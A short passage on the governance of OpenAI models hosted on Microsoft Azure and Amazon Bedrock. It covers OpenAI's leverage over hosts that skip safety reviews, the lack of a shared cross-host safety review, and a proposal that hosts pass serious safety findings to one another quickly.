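The change also gives OpenAI more leverage over a careless host. If Microsoft skipped a safety review today, OpenAI could offer its next model on Bedrock first, or threaten to withhold it from Azure as far as Microsoft's license allowed. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure would still make a complete break very expensive.

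The cloud platforms that host OpenAI's models have no shared safety review. The Deployment Safety Board was an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and there is no public sign that Amazon has joined it or set up its own. If Microsoft found a serious fault in an OpenAI model and withdrew it from Foundry, Amazon could keep selling the same model on Bedrock without knowing why Microsoft had withdrawn it. OpenAI could prevent this by promising in each host's contract to pass on any serious safety finding from another host within a day or two.
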